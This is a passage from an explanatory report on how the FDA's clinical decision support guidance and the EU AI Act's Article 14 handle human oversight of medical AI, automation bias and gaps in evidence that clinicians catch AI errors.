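Under the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that takes a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis from clinical guidelines for the radiologist to review. If the software also finds those features in the image, the FDA regulates it as a device. This includes concept bottleneck models that read X-rays, because their first stage analyses the image.

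The exemption matters more for software that works from symptoms, test results and notes, including some language models. The FDA recommends that developers of such software explain in plain language how it works, what data it learned from and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. This information could help a clinician notice that an AI had missed a test result, but it wouldn't necessarily expose faulty reasoning from correct facts, such as GPT-4's argument for the wrong cancer.

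The FDA recognises that people may not check. In its guidance, it describes automation bias and says that urgency makes it worse. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't qualify for the exemption because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

Even so, the exemption depends on what developers intend clinicians to be able to do. The guidance says developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases", but it doesn't require them to show that clinicians reject wrong recommendations. It also doesn't set out the evidence that image-analysis devices need, because FDA wrote it to explain which software falls outside the device rules.

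### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead makes human oversight a duty. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors a human overseer should catch or require a trial in which clinicians face wrong answers. A developer could provide an override button and a clear display without knowing whether anyone would use them at the right moment.

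The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. The rules for such AI were due to take effect in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products, which the law firm CMS lists as including medical devices.

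Technical standards could still specify what Article 14 leaves vague. Regulators will presume that developers who follow the official standards comply with the parts of the Act those standards cover. But by October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A future standard on oversight could require tests with planted errors, or only a description of the display.

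The duty itself may also change for medical devices. The 2026 amendment lets the European Commission limit individual requirements where other product law protects people equally well. Separately, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical-device rules and the list that ties them to the AI Act. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could take medical devices out of the Act. The European Parliament is due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

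Hospitals could collect the missing evidence themselves. When clinicians correct an AI's outline, as in the heart ultrasound trial, the software can save both versions, but this records only the errors they noticed. To find the others, a second clinician who can't see the AI's answer would have to reread a random sample of accepted results. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If five in every 1,000 unflagged lung scans contained a missed clot, rereading 1,000 of them would reveal at most about five, far too few to tell whether one display helped radiologists more than another.
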